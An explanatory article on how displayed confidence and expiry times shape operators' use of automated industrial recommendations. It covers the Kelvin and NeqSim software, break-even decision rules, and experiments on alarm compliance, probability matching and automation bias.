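# How displayed confidence and expiry times affect operators' use of automated industrial recommendations

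## How an industrial recommendation reaches an operator

An industrial recommendation is a change to a process, machine or schedule that software proposes and a human operator may accept or reject. Examples include a slower speed for an oil-well pump, a lower pressure in a vessel, and a new slot for a job on a factory line. Some systems add two pieces of information to the proposal. Displayed confidence is a number, grade or colour that shows the system's own estimate of how likely the advice is to be right. An expiry time is the time after which nobody can accept the recommendation. In principle, displayed confidence helps an operator decide which proposals to check more closely, and an expiry time stops anyone acting on advice that no longer fits current conditions.

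Operators run equipment that they see mostly through screens. They watch temperatures, pressures and flows, respond to alarms, and adjust setpoints, the target values that automatic controllers hold. A conventional alarm signals that a reading has crossed a limit, and the operator decides how to respond. Advisory software recommends a response, sometimes before any reading has crossed a limit. This can save the operator from having to diagnose the problem, but the operator must now judge a recommendation whose reasoning is only partly visible.

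### Open loop and closed loop

In open loop, a recommendation waits for an operator's approval. In closed loop, the software carries it out itself. (Control engineers also use "open loop" for a controller that receives no feedback from the process, which is a different idea.)

The industrial software company Kelvin sells a platform that supports both modes, and its public documentation covers a recommendation from start to finish. In Kelvin's *243*, a training course for the engineers who review recommendations, the mode is set separately for each pairing of an application with a piece of equipment. A company might run most of its wells in closed loop and keep a few troublesome ones in open loop. According to Kelvin, most operations start in open loop while they check that the recommendations are good, and move equipment to closed loop "as trust builds." A plant can therefore use operators'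 decisions in open loop as grounds to stop requiring their approval later, so how it interprets the record of those decisions matters a good deal.

### One recommendation on the Kelvin platform

Kelvin's developer guide, *Recommendation Messages*, includes a code example that combines three changes into a single recommendation to decrease speed. Two set new motor speeds and the third sets a new valve position. The developer has to specify the equipment, the type of recommendation and the changes, while the description, confidence, expiry time and evidence are optional.

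The confidence field takes a whole number from 1 to 4. According to Kelvin's *Download Recommendations*, the number usually relates to a machine learning model's confidence, but it does not have to. A 3 could come from a model's probability or from an engineer's rule of thumb. This makes it hard to check calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy. Advice marked 80% is calibrated if it is right 80% of the time, but a 3 out of 4 doesn't correspond to a percentage until somebody assigns one.

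The platform also uses the word "confidence" in other senses. Another example in the Kelvin developer guide stores a "confidence" of 0.87 in the recommendation's free-form metadata and leaves the 1-to-4 field empty. The guide gives no rule for converting between the two. It also mentions a confidence level that operations staff report back to data scientists, which would be the staff's judgement of the advice rather than the system's.

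After an application creates a recommendation, the platform checks the equipment's mode (Kelvin, *Recommendation*). In closed loop, the platform accepts the recommendation automatically and applies every change. In open loop, the recommendation appears in the user interface as pending. Operators can find it in several places, but the main equipment table shows recommendations only if someone has added that column (Kelvin, *Recommendations*).

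Opening a pending recommendation brings up a pop-up window with three columns. One holds details such as the equipment and the status. Another lists the proposed actions, showing each proposed value beside the value when the application created the recommendation. The third holds the evidence, which can include charts, images, written explanations and live data. According to the Kelvin training course for operators, a recommendation always contains evidence, but according to the developer guide evidence is optional, so an operator may receive a recommendation without any.

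To cross-check a recommendation, an operator tests it against other plant data before deciding. Reading an evidence panel, even a full one, is not the same, because the developer chooses what the panel shows. If a faulty sensor led to bad advice, a chart of that sensor's readings may well make the advice look sound.

In Kelvin, the operator then accepts or rejects the whole recommendation. An operator who agrees with the two motor speeds but doubts the valve position must take all three changes or none. Rejection is final because a rejected recommendation becomes read-only. The operator can give a reason for rejecting and can add comments at any time, which developers may use to improve the software.

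Accepting a recommendation starts its actions but does not guarantee that they succeed. According to Kelvin's *Control Change*, the platform first checks each new value against any guardrails, which are rules that block values outside set bounds. It then sends the value to the equipment and waits for a reading that matches the request. An operator can therefore see an accepted recommendation in green beside a failed change in red, as Kelvin's *Action a Recommendation* warns.

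If a recommendation has an expiry time and the operator hasn't accepted or rejected it by then, the platform cancels it, and nobody can accept or reject it afterwards. This is called a lapse. Kelvin says recommendations expire for safety, because some changes could pose a risk if carried out too late. A lapse leaves the equipment at its old setting, which may or may not be safer.

If the developer sets no expiry time, the recommendation stays valid indefinitely. An operator could then open a week-old recommendation and compare the recommended value with a "current" value that is also a week old.

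### Two time limits in one package

In the code example, the operator has one hour to decide on the recommendation before it expires. Each control change inside it has a separate five-minute expiry, which applies to writing the new value to the equipment. If no confirmation arrives within that time, the platform marks the change as failed.

The control changes can expire before an operator accepts the recommendation, because Kelvin's source code converts their five-minute limit into a clock time when the application builds the recommendation. If an application creates a recommendation at 09:00, its control changes expire at 09:05 and the recommendation itself expires at 10:00. An operator who accepts at 09:20 is within the recommendation's limit, but the changes expired 15 minutes earlier. Kelvin's guides do not cover what the platform does then. It may mark the changes as failed immediately,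 or another part of the system may give them a new deadline.

Developers can avoid the problem in two ways. They can leave the control change's expiry blank, so that it inherits the recommendation's, or they can use a second field that passes on the limit as a number of seconds. The second field is presumably meant to let the count begin at acceptance, although it is unclear from the code when it begins. Kelvin's *Control Change Messages* specifies that a control change sent outside a recommendation must have an expiry time.

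The hour and the five minutes come from an example clearly meant to show developers the syntax, not to advise real plants, since it publishes a new recommendation every ten seconds, which would overwhelm any operator. Sample records for a single pump in the Kelvin download guide have expiry times about eight hours after creation. That is closer to the length of a shift, but the expiry times had no effect because the pump was in closed loop and the platform accepted each recommendation as soon as it appeared.

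### Whether operators see the confidence value

A system can store a confidence value without showing it to anybody. The Kelvin training course lists the type, equipment, application, creation time, expiry and status in the pop-up, but not confidence. The longer list in the Kelvin guide to acting on recommendations also omits confidence, and puts the expiry under "Advanced Info." An older edition of Kelvin's *Recommendations*, with an example from June 2024, shows the expiry as a date and clock time but no confidence value. A pre-release edition of Kelvin's *Action a Recommendation* doesn't include confidence either.

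This is fairly strong evidence that the standard pop-up does not display the 1-to-4 value, but operators may still see it elsewhere. Hovering over a recommendation on the platform's timeline opens a smaller window with "detailed information," which Kelvin's *View Recommendations* does not itemise. A developer could also write the confidence into the description or the evidence, and a customer could build a separate display from the stored data. The documentation is therefore not enough to establish what operators at any particular site see. Anyone applying research on displayed confidence to a plant needs to check the plant's screens first.

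### Forecasts with uncertainty ranges in NeqSim

Equinor, the Norwegian energy company, publishes a different kind of advisory software in NeqSim, a library for simulating oil and gas processes. The advisory module predicts how a process will behave minutes to days ahead. According to *Package neqsim.process.advisory*, its intended uses include forecasting when a slug of liquid will arrive through a pipeline and assessing the risk that a separator, a vessel that splits oil, gas and water, will flood.

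Each forecast comes with a range. In one example from Equinor's *Advisory Systems and Prediction Results*, the predicted separator pressure is 52.5 bar, with a standard deviation of 2.1 bar. If the errors are normally distributed, the 95% interval is 52.5 ± 1.96 × 2.1, or about 48.4 to 56.6 bar. A second example is a warning that separator pressure will reach 85 bar in 45 minutes, above the limit of 80 bar. The problem is graded as high severity, for which the intended response is "act soon," and the warning suggests reducing the inlet flow or opening a bypass.

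The 45 minutes are a forecast of when the pressure will pass the limit, not an expiry time. Equinor's *Class PredictionResult* has no field for an expiry time or for whether an operator accepted or rejected the advice. To derive an expiry time from the forecast, a company would have to subtract the time the remedy needs to work. If opening the bypass takes ten minutes to bring the pressure down, the advice is useful for about 35 minutes.

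The module also separates several things that a single confidence grade would merge. Severity describes how bad the problem would be, the range describes how far off the forecast might be, and an "overall confidence" value, 0.85 in the example, applies to the prediction as a whole. None of them is the probability that opening the bypass is right. The warning about 85 bar has no range of its own, although the range affects the chance of exceeding 80 bar, which is about 98% with a standard deviation of 2.5 bar and about 84% with 5 bar.

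Equinor advises developers always to show confidence bounds, a clearer commitment to display than anything in Kelvin's guides. But in the sample code of Equinor's *Digital Twin Integration Guide*, the developer enters the uncertainties by hand, at 0.5 bar for pressure and 1 °C for temperature. Unless someone compares such figures with the model's past errors, the resulting "95% interval" could contain the true value much less than 95% of the time. Equinor also labels its main usage example as conceptual and in need of integration, so the module shows what an advisory display could contain but is not evidence of what operators see.

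### Counting good and bad decisions

Judging how well operators use recommendations requires knowing whether each one was right and whether an operator accepted it. The table below sorts 100 hypothetical recommendations by both. A recommendation counts as "right" if carrying it out would have left the plant better off than changing nothing.

| | Advice right | Advice wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
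| **Accepted** | 65 (good decision) | 5 (over-reliance) | 70 |
| **Not accepted** | 5 (neglect) | 25 (good decision) | 30 |
| **Total** | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Over-reliance means following wrong advice, or missing a problem because the system did not report it. Neglect means rejecting or ignoring correct advice, or letting it expire. The acceptance rate is the share of all recommendations, right or wrong, that operators accept. In this table it is 70%.

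Now suppose that a second crew receives the same 100 recommendations and accepts seven out of ten without regard to quality. They accept 49 of the 70 right ones and 21 of the 30 wrong ones. Their acceptance rate is also 70%. But the first crew made 90 good decisions and the second made 58. The first crew followed 17% of the wrong advice, and the second followed 70% of it. The difference between them is discrimination, the ability to separate right advice from wrong, and the acceptance rate does not register it at all. (Which crew's errors do more damage depends on what each kind of error costs.)

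The acceptance rate also depends on which recommendations a plant counts. If ten of the first crew's 30 unaccepted recommendations lapsed, the rate is 70% of all recommendations but 78% of those that somebody answered. The Kelvin guide describes an expired recommendation as automatically rejected, while the Kelvin timeline page treats "expired" as a separate outcome. Including closed-loop records that the platform accepted automatically would also raise the rate, even though no operator made a decision. In one sample from the Kelvin download guide, the platform accepted all five recommendations this way, and four of them proposed no action.

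The bottom row of the table is harder to fill in than the top because engineers can observe the result of a change only if the operator accepts it. When the operator rejects a recommendation or lets it lapse, they have to estimate what the change would have done from a simulation or from comparable equipment. This is one reason so much of the research takes place in simulators, where the experimenter knows which advice is right.

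For alerts, the corresponding measure of the system's quality is positive predictive value, the share of alerts that point to a real problem. It depends heavily on how common problems are. Consider a detector that catches 90% of faults and raises a false alert in 5% of healthy hours. If 100 hours in 10,000 contain a fault, it produces 90 true alerts and 495 false ones, a positive predictive value of about 15%. If 2,000 of the hours contain a fault, it produces 1,800 true alerts and 400 false ones, a value of about 82%. An operator who dismisses many alerts may therefore be responding sensibly to a plant where faults are rare.

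Positive predictive value leaves out the faults that the detector missed, ten in the first case and 200 in the second. The two-by-two table also omits them because it includes only recommendations that the system issued. Researchers therefore separate compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is taking no action when the system is silent. An operator who responds to every alarm but still checks for faults when no alarm sounds has high compliance and low reliance. Researchers also commonly call over-reliance "misuse" and neglect of automation "disuse". "Over-reliance" is broader than this sense of "reliance", since it covers obeying a false alarm as well as assuming that all is well when the system has missed a fault.

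## When accepting, checking or rejecting a recommendation pays

Over-reliance and neglect rarely do equal harm. Rejecting a good recommended pump speed might lose a little production, while accepting a bad one might damage the pump. An operator therefore has to consider both how likely the advice is to be right and how much harm each kind of error would do. Decision theory offers a simple rule for making this choice, and researchers can also use it to judge operators' decisions.

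### The break-even probability

Suppose a recommendation is right with probability p. If the operator accepts it, the plant gains B when the advice is right and loses C when it is wrong. Both amounts are relative to leaving the equipment alone, so rejecting is worth zero. On average, accepting is worth

pB − (1 − p)C

This is above zero when p is greater than C/(B + C), the break-even probability.

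Suppose accepting right advice gains 1,000 and accepting wrong advice loses 3,000. Accepting breaks even when the advice has a 75% chance of being right (3,000/4,000). At an 80% chance, accepting gains 200 on average. At 60%, it loses 600 on average, even though the advice is right more often than not.

No single cut-off suits every recommendation, because the ratio of B to C differs between recommendations and can change while one waits. If a recommendation loses value with age and B falls to 500, the break-even probability rises to about 0.86.

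Displayed confidence can serve as p only if it is calibrated. Operators may also have information that the software lacks, such as that a sensor has been drifting all week, and their own p should take it into account.

### Adding a cross-check

Now suppose the operator can find out for certain whether the advice is right, using time and effort valued at k. They check every time and accept the advice only when it is right, so checking is worth pB − k.

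Checking is better than accepting straight away when k is below (1 − p)C, the average loss the check avoids. It is better than rejecting straight away when k is below pB, the average gain the check captures. If k is 400 in the same illustration, the operator should reject when p is below 0.40, check when p is between 0.40 and about 0.87, and accept when p is higher. The table shows the average value of each choice at four probabilities.

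| Probability that the advice is right | Reject | Check | Accept | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | −100 | −1,800 | Reject |
| 0.60 | 0 | 200 | −600 | Check |
| 0.80 | 0 | 400 | 200 | Check |
| 0.95 | 0 | 550 | 800 | Accept |

At 0.80 the advice is above the original break-even of 0.75, but checking it is still worth more than accepting it. A more expensive check narrows the middle zone, where checking is best, from both sides. Once k exceeds BC/(B + C), which is 750 here, the zone disappears and the operator has a single cut-off at 0.75. The same cut-off applies when there is too little time left to check.

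The three-zone rule comes from medicine. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a suspected disease. The doctor should withhold treatment if the probability is below the lower threshold, treat without further tests if it is above the upper one, and test and act on the result if it is in between. A staged alert could in principle show a plant operator which of the three zones applies.

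### Responses to alarms that nobody could check

Wiczorek and Manzey (2010), in *Is Operators’ Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, studied the simpler case, in which no check is possible. Their 56 participants (mean age 27) did two jobs at once in a simulated chemical plant. They ordered chemicals, with 15 seconds to work out the difference between the amount required and the amount in stock. They also inspected containers of finished product, which arrived 7.5 times a minute, each with a red light (an alarm) or a green one. Participants could click "repair" or let the container pass, and the light was their only data about it.

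In every group, the alarm system caught 80% of faulty containers and raised a false alarm for 40% of non-faulty ones. The researchers varied only how common faulty containers were, which gave the five groups alarms with positive predictive values of 0.10, 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90. Participants practised on 100 containers, with a sound after each wrong decision, and then did both jobs together for two blocks of 13 minutes. The analysis used the second block.

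A correct decision about a container earned two points and a wrong one lost two. Repairing a faulty container instead of ignoring it was therefore worth four points, and repairing a sound one cost four, which puts the break-even probability at 0.5. To earn the most points, participants should have ignored every alarm at 0.10 and 0.30 and answered every alarm at 0.70 and 0.90. (Repairs also took time away from ordering, so the true break-even was probably a little above 0.5.)

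Participants answered more than 90% of alarms when reliability was 0.70 or 0.90. At lower values, their response rates were close to the reliability they perceived. Response rates rose sharply between 0.50 and 0.70. The researchers measured perceived reliability by asking participants, after practice, how many correct and incorrect signals they had seen. Their estimates were fairly accurate, though too low at 0.70 and 0.90 and too high at 0.10. Across participants, perceived reliability and response rate correlated at 0.65.

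Participants also rated their trust in the alarms by marking a 20-centimetre line. The analysis found that perceived reliability affected response rates directly, rather than through trust as many theories hold. Trust was lowest at a reliability of 0.50 and higher for alarms that were nearly always false, so participants may have been rating how predictable the alarms were.

A single rating from 56 people is weak evidence against a role for trust in general. Wiczorek and Manzey also suggest that the result may depend on people being unable to check the alarms. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a survey of operators' trust as a measure of how they respond to advice.

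### Probability matching

The response rates at the lower values looked like probability matching, which means choosing an option about as often as it turns out to be right. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* (Saldana, Claidière and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one button wins on 70% of trials and another wins on the remaining 30%. Someone who always presses the better button wins 70% of the time, while someone who presses it on a random 70% of trials and the other button on the rest wins only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

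This example assumes that accepting a correct recommendation gains 1,000, accepting a wrong one loses 3,000, and the operator checks none of them. If each recommendation is 80% likely to be right, accepting all of them gains an average of 200 per recommendation, while accepting a random 80% gains 160. If each is only 60% likely to be right, rejecting all of them gains and loses nothing, while accepting a random 60% loses an average of 360 per recommendation.

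Matching loses value because the person can't tell which advice is wrong. Only the second of the two hypothetical crews described earlier was matching, so an acceptance rate equal to the system's accuracy does not by itself show that operators are matching.

Group averages can mislead in a similar way. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) report individual results from an experiment that appears to involve the same 56 people. Thirty-five answered at least 90% of alarms or ignored at least 90%. The smooth rise in the averages came partly from combining people who answered nearly every alarm with people who answered almost none.

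At a reliability of 0.50, every strategy earns the same number of points. Of the 44 people in the other four groups, 28 used the strategy that earned the most, which was to answer either every alarm or none. Most of the other 16 answered some alarms and ignored others, usually answering a somewhat higher proportion than the alarms' reliability. As a whole, the 44 did better than the term "matching" suggests, but over a third gave up points even though the experimenters had told them the true reliability.

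An older experiment, *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), found much more matching. It gave 138 undergraduates a demanding main task and alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched, and about 10% responded to all of the alarms or none of them. Participants in the later experiment had long practice with feedback, which may account for some of the difference, but the experiments differed in too many ways to be sure.

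Researchers still disagree about why people match. Matching may be an intuitive response that people have to reason their way out of, or people may be looking for a pattern in a random sequence. Saldana and colleagues favour a version of the second explanation. In their game of choosing shapes for money, people chose the best option more often as they gained experience. They also chose it more often with three options than with two, perhaps because patterns were harder to search for. Operators have better reason than these players to look for patterns, since real faults often follow one.

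Manzey and colleagues conclude that a plant might as well automate the response, in effect running closed loop, when nobody can check an alarm and more than half of the alarms are true. But one half is the right cut-off only if responding to a false alarm and ignoring a true one are equally harmful. In the illustration above, the cut-off would be three quarters.

### Responses to alarms that people could check

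In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let 80 students use a check that was always correct. Each check took about eight seconds, during which the students could not order chemicals. The researchers expected the students to check most at 0.50, where uncertainty is greatest, and least at 0.10 and 0.90.

A rough calculation from the points gives a similar prediction. In the first experiment, participants in the three lower groups completed an order about every 10 seconds, at 1.5 points each, so they could have earned a little over one point in the eight seconds a check took. Under the three-zone rule, checking is then worthwhile only between about 0.3 and 0.7.

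At 0.90, the students mostly accepted the alarms without checking them, as expected. But at 0.10, they still checked nearly all of them, although nine out of ten were false. They made the correct decision on 98% of alarms in that group, but did less of their other work. Across the three lower groups, they completed about 61 orders per block, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

A third experiment, with 60 students, lengthened the check to about 14 seconds. By the same rough calculation, each check now lost a student about two points, enough to nearly eliminate the checking zone. Students checked slightly less often, but checking remained the most common response from 0.10 to 0.70.

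The students may have thought that missing a fault in a chemical plant was worse than raising a false alarm, even though both were scored the same. If so, they were applying the rule with their own weights for the two errors. Almost any pattern of checking looks sensible under some choice of B and C, so a plant has to estimate both before it can judge whether its operators' decisions are irrational.

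### A simulated operator with two thresholds

*Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Venger and Dozortsev, 2023) uses a computer simulation that includes the operator. The simulated process starts at a value of 50 and drifts up and down at random, and a disaster occurs if it passes 100. An AI system looks two steps ahead and recommends stopping the process when it predicts a disaster. It also raises alarms at random on 30% of steps.

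When an alarm arrives, the simulated operator compares an imprecise reading of the process with two thresholds. If the reading is below the lower threshold, the operator rejects the advice and carries on. If it is above the upper threshold, the operator stops the process. If it is between the two, the operator lets the process run for one more step and looks again, which represents a cross-check.

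The two thresholds represent two aspects of anxiety, "apprehension" and "doubt". An operator with more apprehension tolerates less risk of disaster, which reduces the upper threshold. An operator with more doubt needs more certainty before carrying on, which reduces the lower threshold. Combining the two aspects gives four extreme strategies.

| Strategy | Lower threshold | Upper threshold | Typical behaviour |
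|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme risk | High | High | Usually rejects the advice to stop |
| Moderate risk | Medium | High | Often checks, seldom stops at once |
| Moderate risk avoidance | Low | Medium | Checks at low readings, stops at middling ones |
| Extreme risk avoidance | Low | Low | Usually stops |

Stopping lost 200 points, and correctly carrying on through a false alarm earned 100. Venger and Dozortsev deducted no points for a disaster. Instead, they ruled out any strategy that averaged more than 0.05 disasters per 1,000 steps and looked for the highest score among the rest.

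In the preprint by Venger and Dozortsev, when threats were rare, the operator's reading was accurate and the AI missed nothing, the best thresholds were 75 and 85, between extreme and moderate risk. They scored 20,242 points with 0.05 disasters per run, right at the limit. An operator who used 75 for both thresholds, and so never checked, scored 19,903 with 0.015 disasters per run. The best-scoring strategy therefore earned under 2% more but had over three times as many disasters. These disaster rates are not precise, because they come from ten and three disasters in 200 runs per strategy.

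The other scenario had more frequent threats, a less accurate reading and an AI that sometimes missed a threat. An operator who assumed that no warning from the AI meant safety had too many disasters even with the most cautious thresholds. When the operator relied less on the absence of a warning, the best thresholds were 60 and 70 with a one-point penalty for each check. With a 50-point penalty, the best value for both was 65, which left no room for checking. This agrees with the three-zone rule, in which a high enough penalty for checking removes the middle zone.

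The extreme risk strategy was never the best in its pure form. Extreme risk avoidance was best only under a stricter limit on disasters. These results describe which strategies would work under the simulation's assumptions. No human took part, so the results are not evidence of how operators behave or of whether anxiety divides into these two parts.

### Costs that the simple rule leaves out

**Workload.** Operators have less reason to check a recommendation when they have more other work to do. Manzey and colleagues ran a fourth experiment in which 60 students had a third task. At 0.70 they now accepted most alarms without checking, and at 0.10 they ignored most of them, although at 0.30 they still mainly checked. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) formally models a related choice, between accepting an AI's answer and working out one's own. In this model, a rational person may accept the AI's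 answer even when their own would be more accurate, because working it out takes effort. A busy operator's over-reliance may therefore be a reasonable response to their workload, and better confidence ratings alone might not reduce it.

B and C are the plant's gains and losses, but operators also have reputations to protect. Venger and Dozortsev describe a "motivational trap" in which operators look good only when they reject wrong advice. If they accept right advice, the software gets the credit. If they accept wrong advice or reject right advice, they seem unskilled.

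Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, measured a similar effect among 450 remote workers in the United States. The workers sorted images, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. They all knew that the person evaluating them for further work had been instructed to judge only their expected accuracy. Some knew that the evaluator would see only their accuracy. Others knew that the evaluator would also see how often they switched to the AI's answer, which lowered their switching rate from 30.5% to 26.2% and their accuracy from 79.1% to 76.4%.

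Sorting images for half an hour is very different from running a plant, where wrongly accepting a recommendation can cause physical damage. But industrial platforms record who accepted each recommendation, so the concern could well arise there too. Fear of blame could also push plant operators towards accepting recommendations, if managers ask for an explanation only when someone overrides the software.

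Real checks make mistakes. Suppose a check confirms 90% of right advice, exposes 90% of wrong advice and still costs 400. Its average value is 900p − 300(1 − p) − 400, and it pays only when p is between about 0.58 and 0.82, compared with 0.40 to 0.87 for the perfect check. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) gives the general formulas for imperfect medical tests. The calculation here assumes that the check's errors are unrelated to the advice's errors, so a check that relies on the same faulty sensor as the advice is worth much less.

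A rare but very large loss pushes the break-even probability towards 0 if rejecting the recommendation risks that loss, or towards 1 if accepting it does. For example, if a needless shutdown costs 200,000 and a justified one saves 19.8 million, the break-even probability of a shutdown recommendation is 1%, so accepting pays even if 95% of such recommendations are wrong. For high-risk settings where nobody can check an alarm, Manzey and colleagues recommend clear and binding orders on how to respond, so that operators don't have to decide for themselves.

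People find such low thresholds hard to accept. De Rooij and colleagues reviewed studies that asked health workers how likely tuberculosis had to be before they would treat it. The typical answer was 52.5% among 28 professionals in Rwanda and 25% among 242 in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh. Most thresholds calculated from the harms of the disease and the treatment were between 2% and 6%. One explanation is that clinicians feel worse about harm they cause than about harm they fail to prevent. Including cost and regret raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9% in Rwanda but made little difference in the South Asian study.

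If accepting a recommendation could cause a disaster, a plant needs a lot of evidence that the advice is reliable. With a gain of 1,000 when the advice is right and a loss of 999,000 when it is wrong, the advice must be right 99.9% of the time to break even. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in 1,000, the plant would need about 3,000 comparable recommendations in a row without an error.

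## Accepting wrong advice in simulated plants and factory inspection

A long run of correct recommendations gives operators good reason to trust the next one. It may also lead them to check less carefully and so accept a wrong recommendation. To measure this, researchers need to give people wrong advice at a known moment, along with enough data to show that it is wrong.

### How people come to follow wrong advice

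Automation bias is the tendency to favour a computer's advice over other information. Complacency means monitoring or checking an automated system too little. Someone who follows wrong advice makes a commission error. The experiments below mostly concern this form of over-reliance.

In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey attributed complacency and most automation bias to how operators divide their attention. When an operator has several jobs, a reliable aid can seem to need very little attention. How far attention shifts depends on the person, the situation and the system.

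*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes how people could come to check automated advice less over time. Each correct piece of advice increases their trust, so they check less. Checking less has no bad consequences as long as the advice stays correct, so the habit grows stronger. A failure reduces trust and prompts more checking, and the researchers expected one failure to have a much larger effect than one success.

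People can follow wrong advice without looking at the data they need, after looking at the data without taking it in, or despite noticing a contradiction. A recommendation screen that requires operators to open the relevant charts could prevent incomplete checks, but it would do little for someone who opens a chart and doesn't notice what is on it.

### Following a wrong diagnosis in a life-support simulator

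Manzey and colleagues ran two experiments with a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system controls oxygen, cabin pressure and other conditions automatically until a fault occurs. In the first experiment, 56 engineering students (average age 24) trained for one long session and took the test on another day.

When an alarm came on, the students had to work out which of nine faults had occurred, order the right repair from a menu and keep the system stable during the 60-second repair. They also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

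One group of 14 students diagnosed the faults without help. Three other groups of 14 had an aid that gave a diagnosis, with different amounts of further support.

| What the aid did | Average time to identify a fault | Students who followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a diagnosis | 28.3 seconds | 6 of 14 |
| Gave a diagnosis and listed the actions needed | 28.5 seconds | 7 of 14 |
| Gave a diagnosis, listed the actions and carried them out once the student confirmed | 20.9 seconds | 5 of 14 |

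The most automated aid worked much like Kelvin's platform in open loop.

Students could check a diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flows and graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. Most faults took two to four readings to confirm, and the hardest also required adjusting the system and watching what happened. The researchers told the students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses over three 40-minute blocks, and then a wrong one.

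Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis. Without an aid, 13 of 14 students identified the same fault correctly, which suggests that the wrong advice misled many students who could have diagnosed it themselves. With only 42 people, the 43% is imprecise (95% confidence interval about 29% to 58%). In two earlier experiments by Bahner and colleagues with similar tasks, the rates were 21% and 75%, so how often people follow wrong advice varies widely between experiments.

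The three aids did not differ significantly in how many students they misled, but groups of 14 are too small to rule out a sizeable difference. Manzey and colleagues also describe a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder, in which pilots dealt with simulated icing on an aircraft. Wrong advice did more harm when the aid recommended a response as well as locating the ice. The pilots often followed the advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it, which suggests professional training does not remove the problem.

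### Whether the aid was still worth having

Students with an aid diagnosed almost every fault correctly when the aid was right, while the group without one diagnosed about 91% correctly. Over all 19 faults, including the one the aid got wrong, students with an aid were right about 98% of the time.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how reliable the aid had to be. If the aid is right with probability r, and students diagnose correctly 100% of the time when it is right and 57% of the time when it is wrong, their overall accuracy is r + 0.57(1 − r). This exceeds 91% when r is above about 0.79. The estimate assumes that students would keep following 43% of wrong diagnoses even if the aid failed often, which is unlikely. It also treats all wrong diagnoses as equally harmful, although one that damages equipment could outweigh many small gains.

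The most automated aid also saved time, partly because students confirmed its diagnoses sooner. For the hardest faults, they skipped more of the checks that required adjusting the system. Students benefited immediately from confirming quickly, because the aid then did the rest of the work.

In an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues (2002), summarised by Manzey and colleagues, an aid acted by itself unless the participant vetoed the action within a fixed interval. Agreeing early could not speed up the repair, so participants had less reason to hurry. They spent more time cross-checking than participants whose aid left the actions to them. However, time pressure and practice also differed between the conditions, so the veto may not have caused the extra checking.

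When the students returned to working without help, those who had used the most automated aid were also slightly worse at keeping the system stable than they had been at the start, while those who had used the other two aids had improved. Users of the most automated aid could still diagnose faults, but they had missed the practice in controlling the system by hand, which an operator may need to do after rejecting a recommendation.

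### Checking the data without noticing the contradiction

Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading needed to show that it was wrong, and seven had made an incomplete check. Plant staff who relied on records of which charts operators opened would therefore have classed most of these errors as properly checked decisions.

The students who caught the error spent more time on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who missed it spent no longer than usual. Manzey and colleagues took this as a sign that the second group had looked without paying attention. But people linger on a reading once they notice something odd, so noticing the error may have caused the extra time rather than resulted from it.

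The second experiment tested this more directly with 88 engineering students, who all used the most automated aid. As soon as a student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, which was wrong, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked which readings the student had opened and what those readings showed.

Eleven students followed the wrong diagnosis. Six had not opened all the readings they needed. Of the five who had, four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these four said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, but it was much lower. Only the fifth knew that the data contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he could not give a clear reason. Among the 77 students who caught the error, only four could not recall every reading they had checked.

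This is better evidence for inattentive checking, because most of the students who followed the advice seem not to have registered the evidence against it. It gives little support to the idea that people usually weigh the evidence and decide to trust the computer. But it comes from very few people, and the students' memories may have shifted to fit the decision they had just made.

A plant could respond by asking operators to use a reading instead of just opening it before they accept a recommendation. For example, they might enter the nitrogen flow or state whether it is above or below the expected value. Neither experiment tested such a requirement. It would take time on every recommendation, so the three-zone rule suggests limiting it to cases where a check is worth the time.

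### The effect of seeing the aid fail

The second experiment also varied the students' experience with the aid. Half of them saw it give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. All the students then received either five or 20 correct diagnoses before the final wrong one. The table shows how many followed it.

| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
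|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| **Total** | **9 of 44 (20%)** | **2 of 44 (5%)** |

Students who had seen a failure were much less likely to follow the wrong diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant, but with only 11 errors in total the evidence is not strong. An exact test on the same counts gives a p-value of about 0.05. Nearly all of the difference comes from the students who had only five correct diagnoses in between. After 20 correct diagnoses, the two groups made three and two errors. The benefit of an early failure may fade, or the numbers may be too small to show it.

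Seeing an early failure seems to have had a more lasting effect on the students' checking. In the groups with 20 correct diagnoses, students who had seen an early failure opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for the others, and the gap persisted throughout the session. Their trust in the aid fell sharply after the failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but their checking did not decline as trust returned. Operators who say in a survey that they trust a system again may therefore still be checking it.

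The number of correct diagnoses made little difference to errors. Six of 44 students followed the wrong advice after five correct diagnoses, and five of 44 did so after 20. This does not fit well with the idea that people steadily become more complacent as correct advice accumulates. In the first experiment, students opened fewer readings over time, but they mainly skipped useful but nonessential ones. They still opened about 93% of the essential ones, which looks more like learning to check efficiently than growing careless.

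Both experiments lasted hours, while an operator may use the same software for years. A decline too slow to detect in an afternoon could still matter in a plant. The students also knew researchers were watching them, and they had just been told to check every diagnosis.

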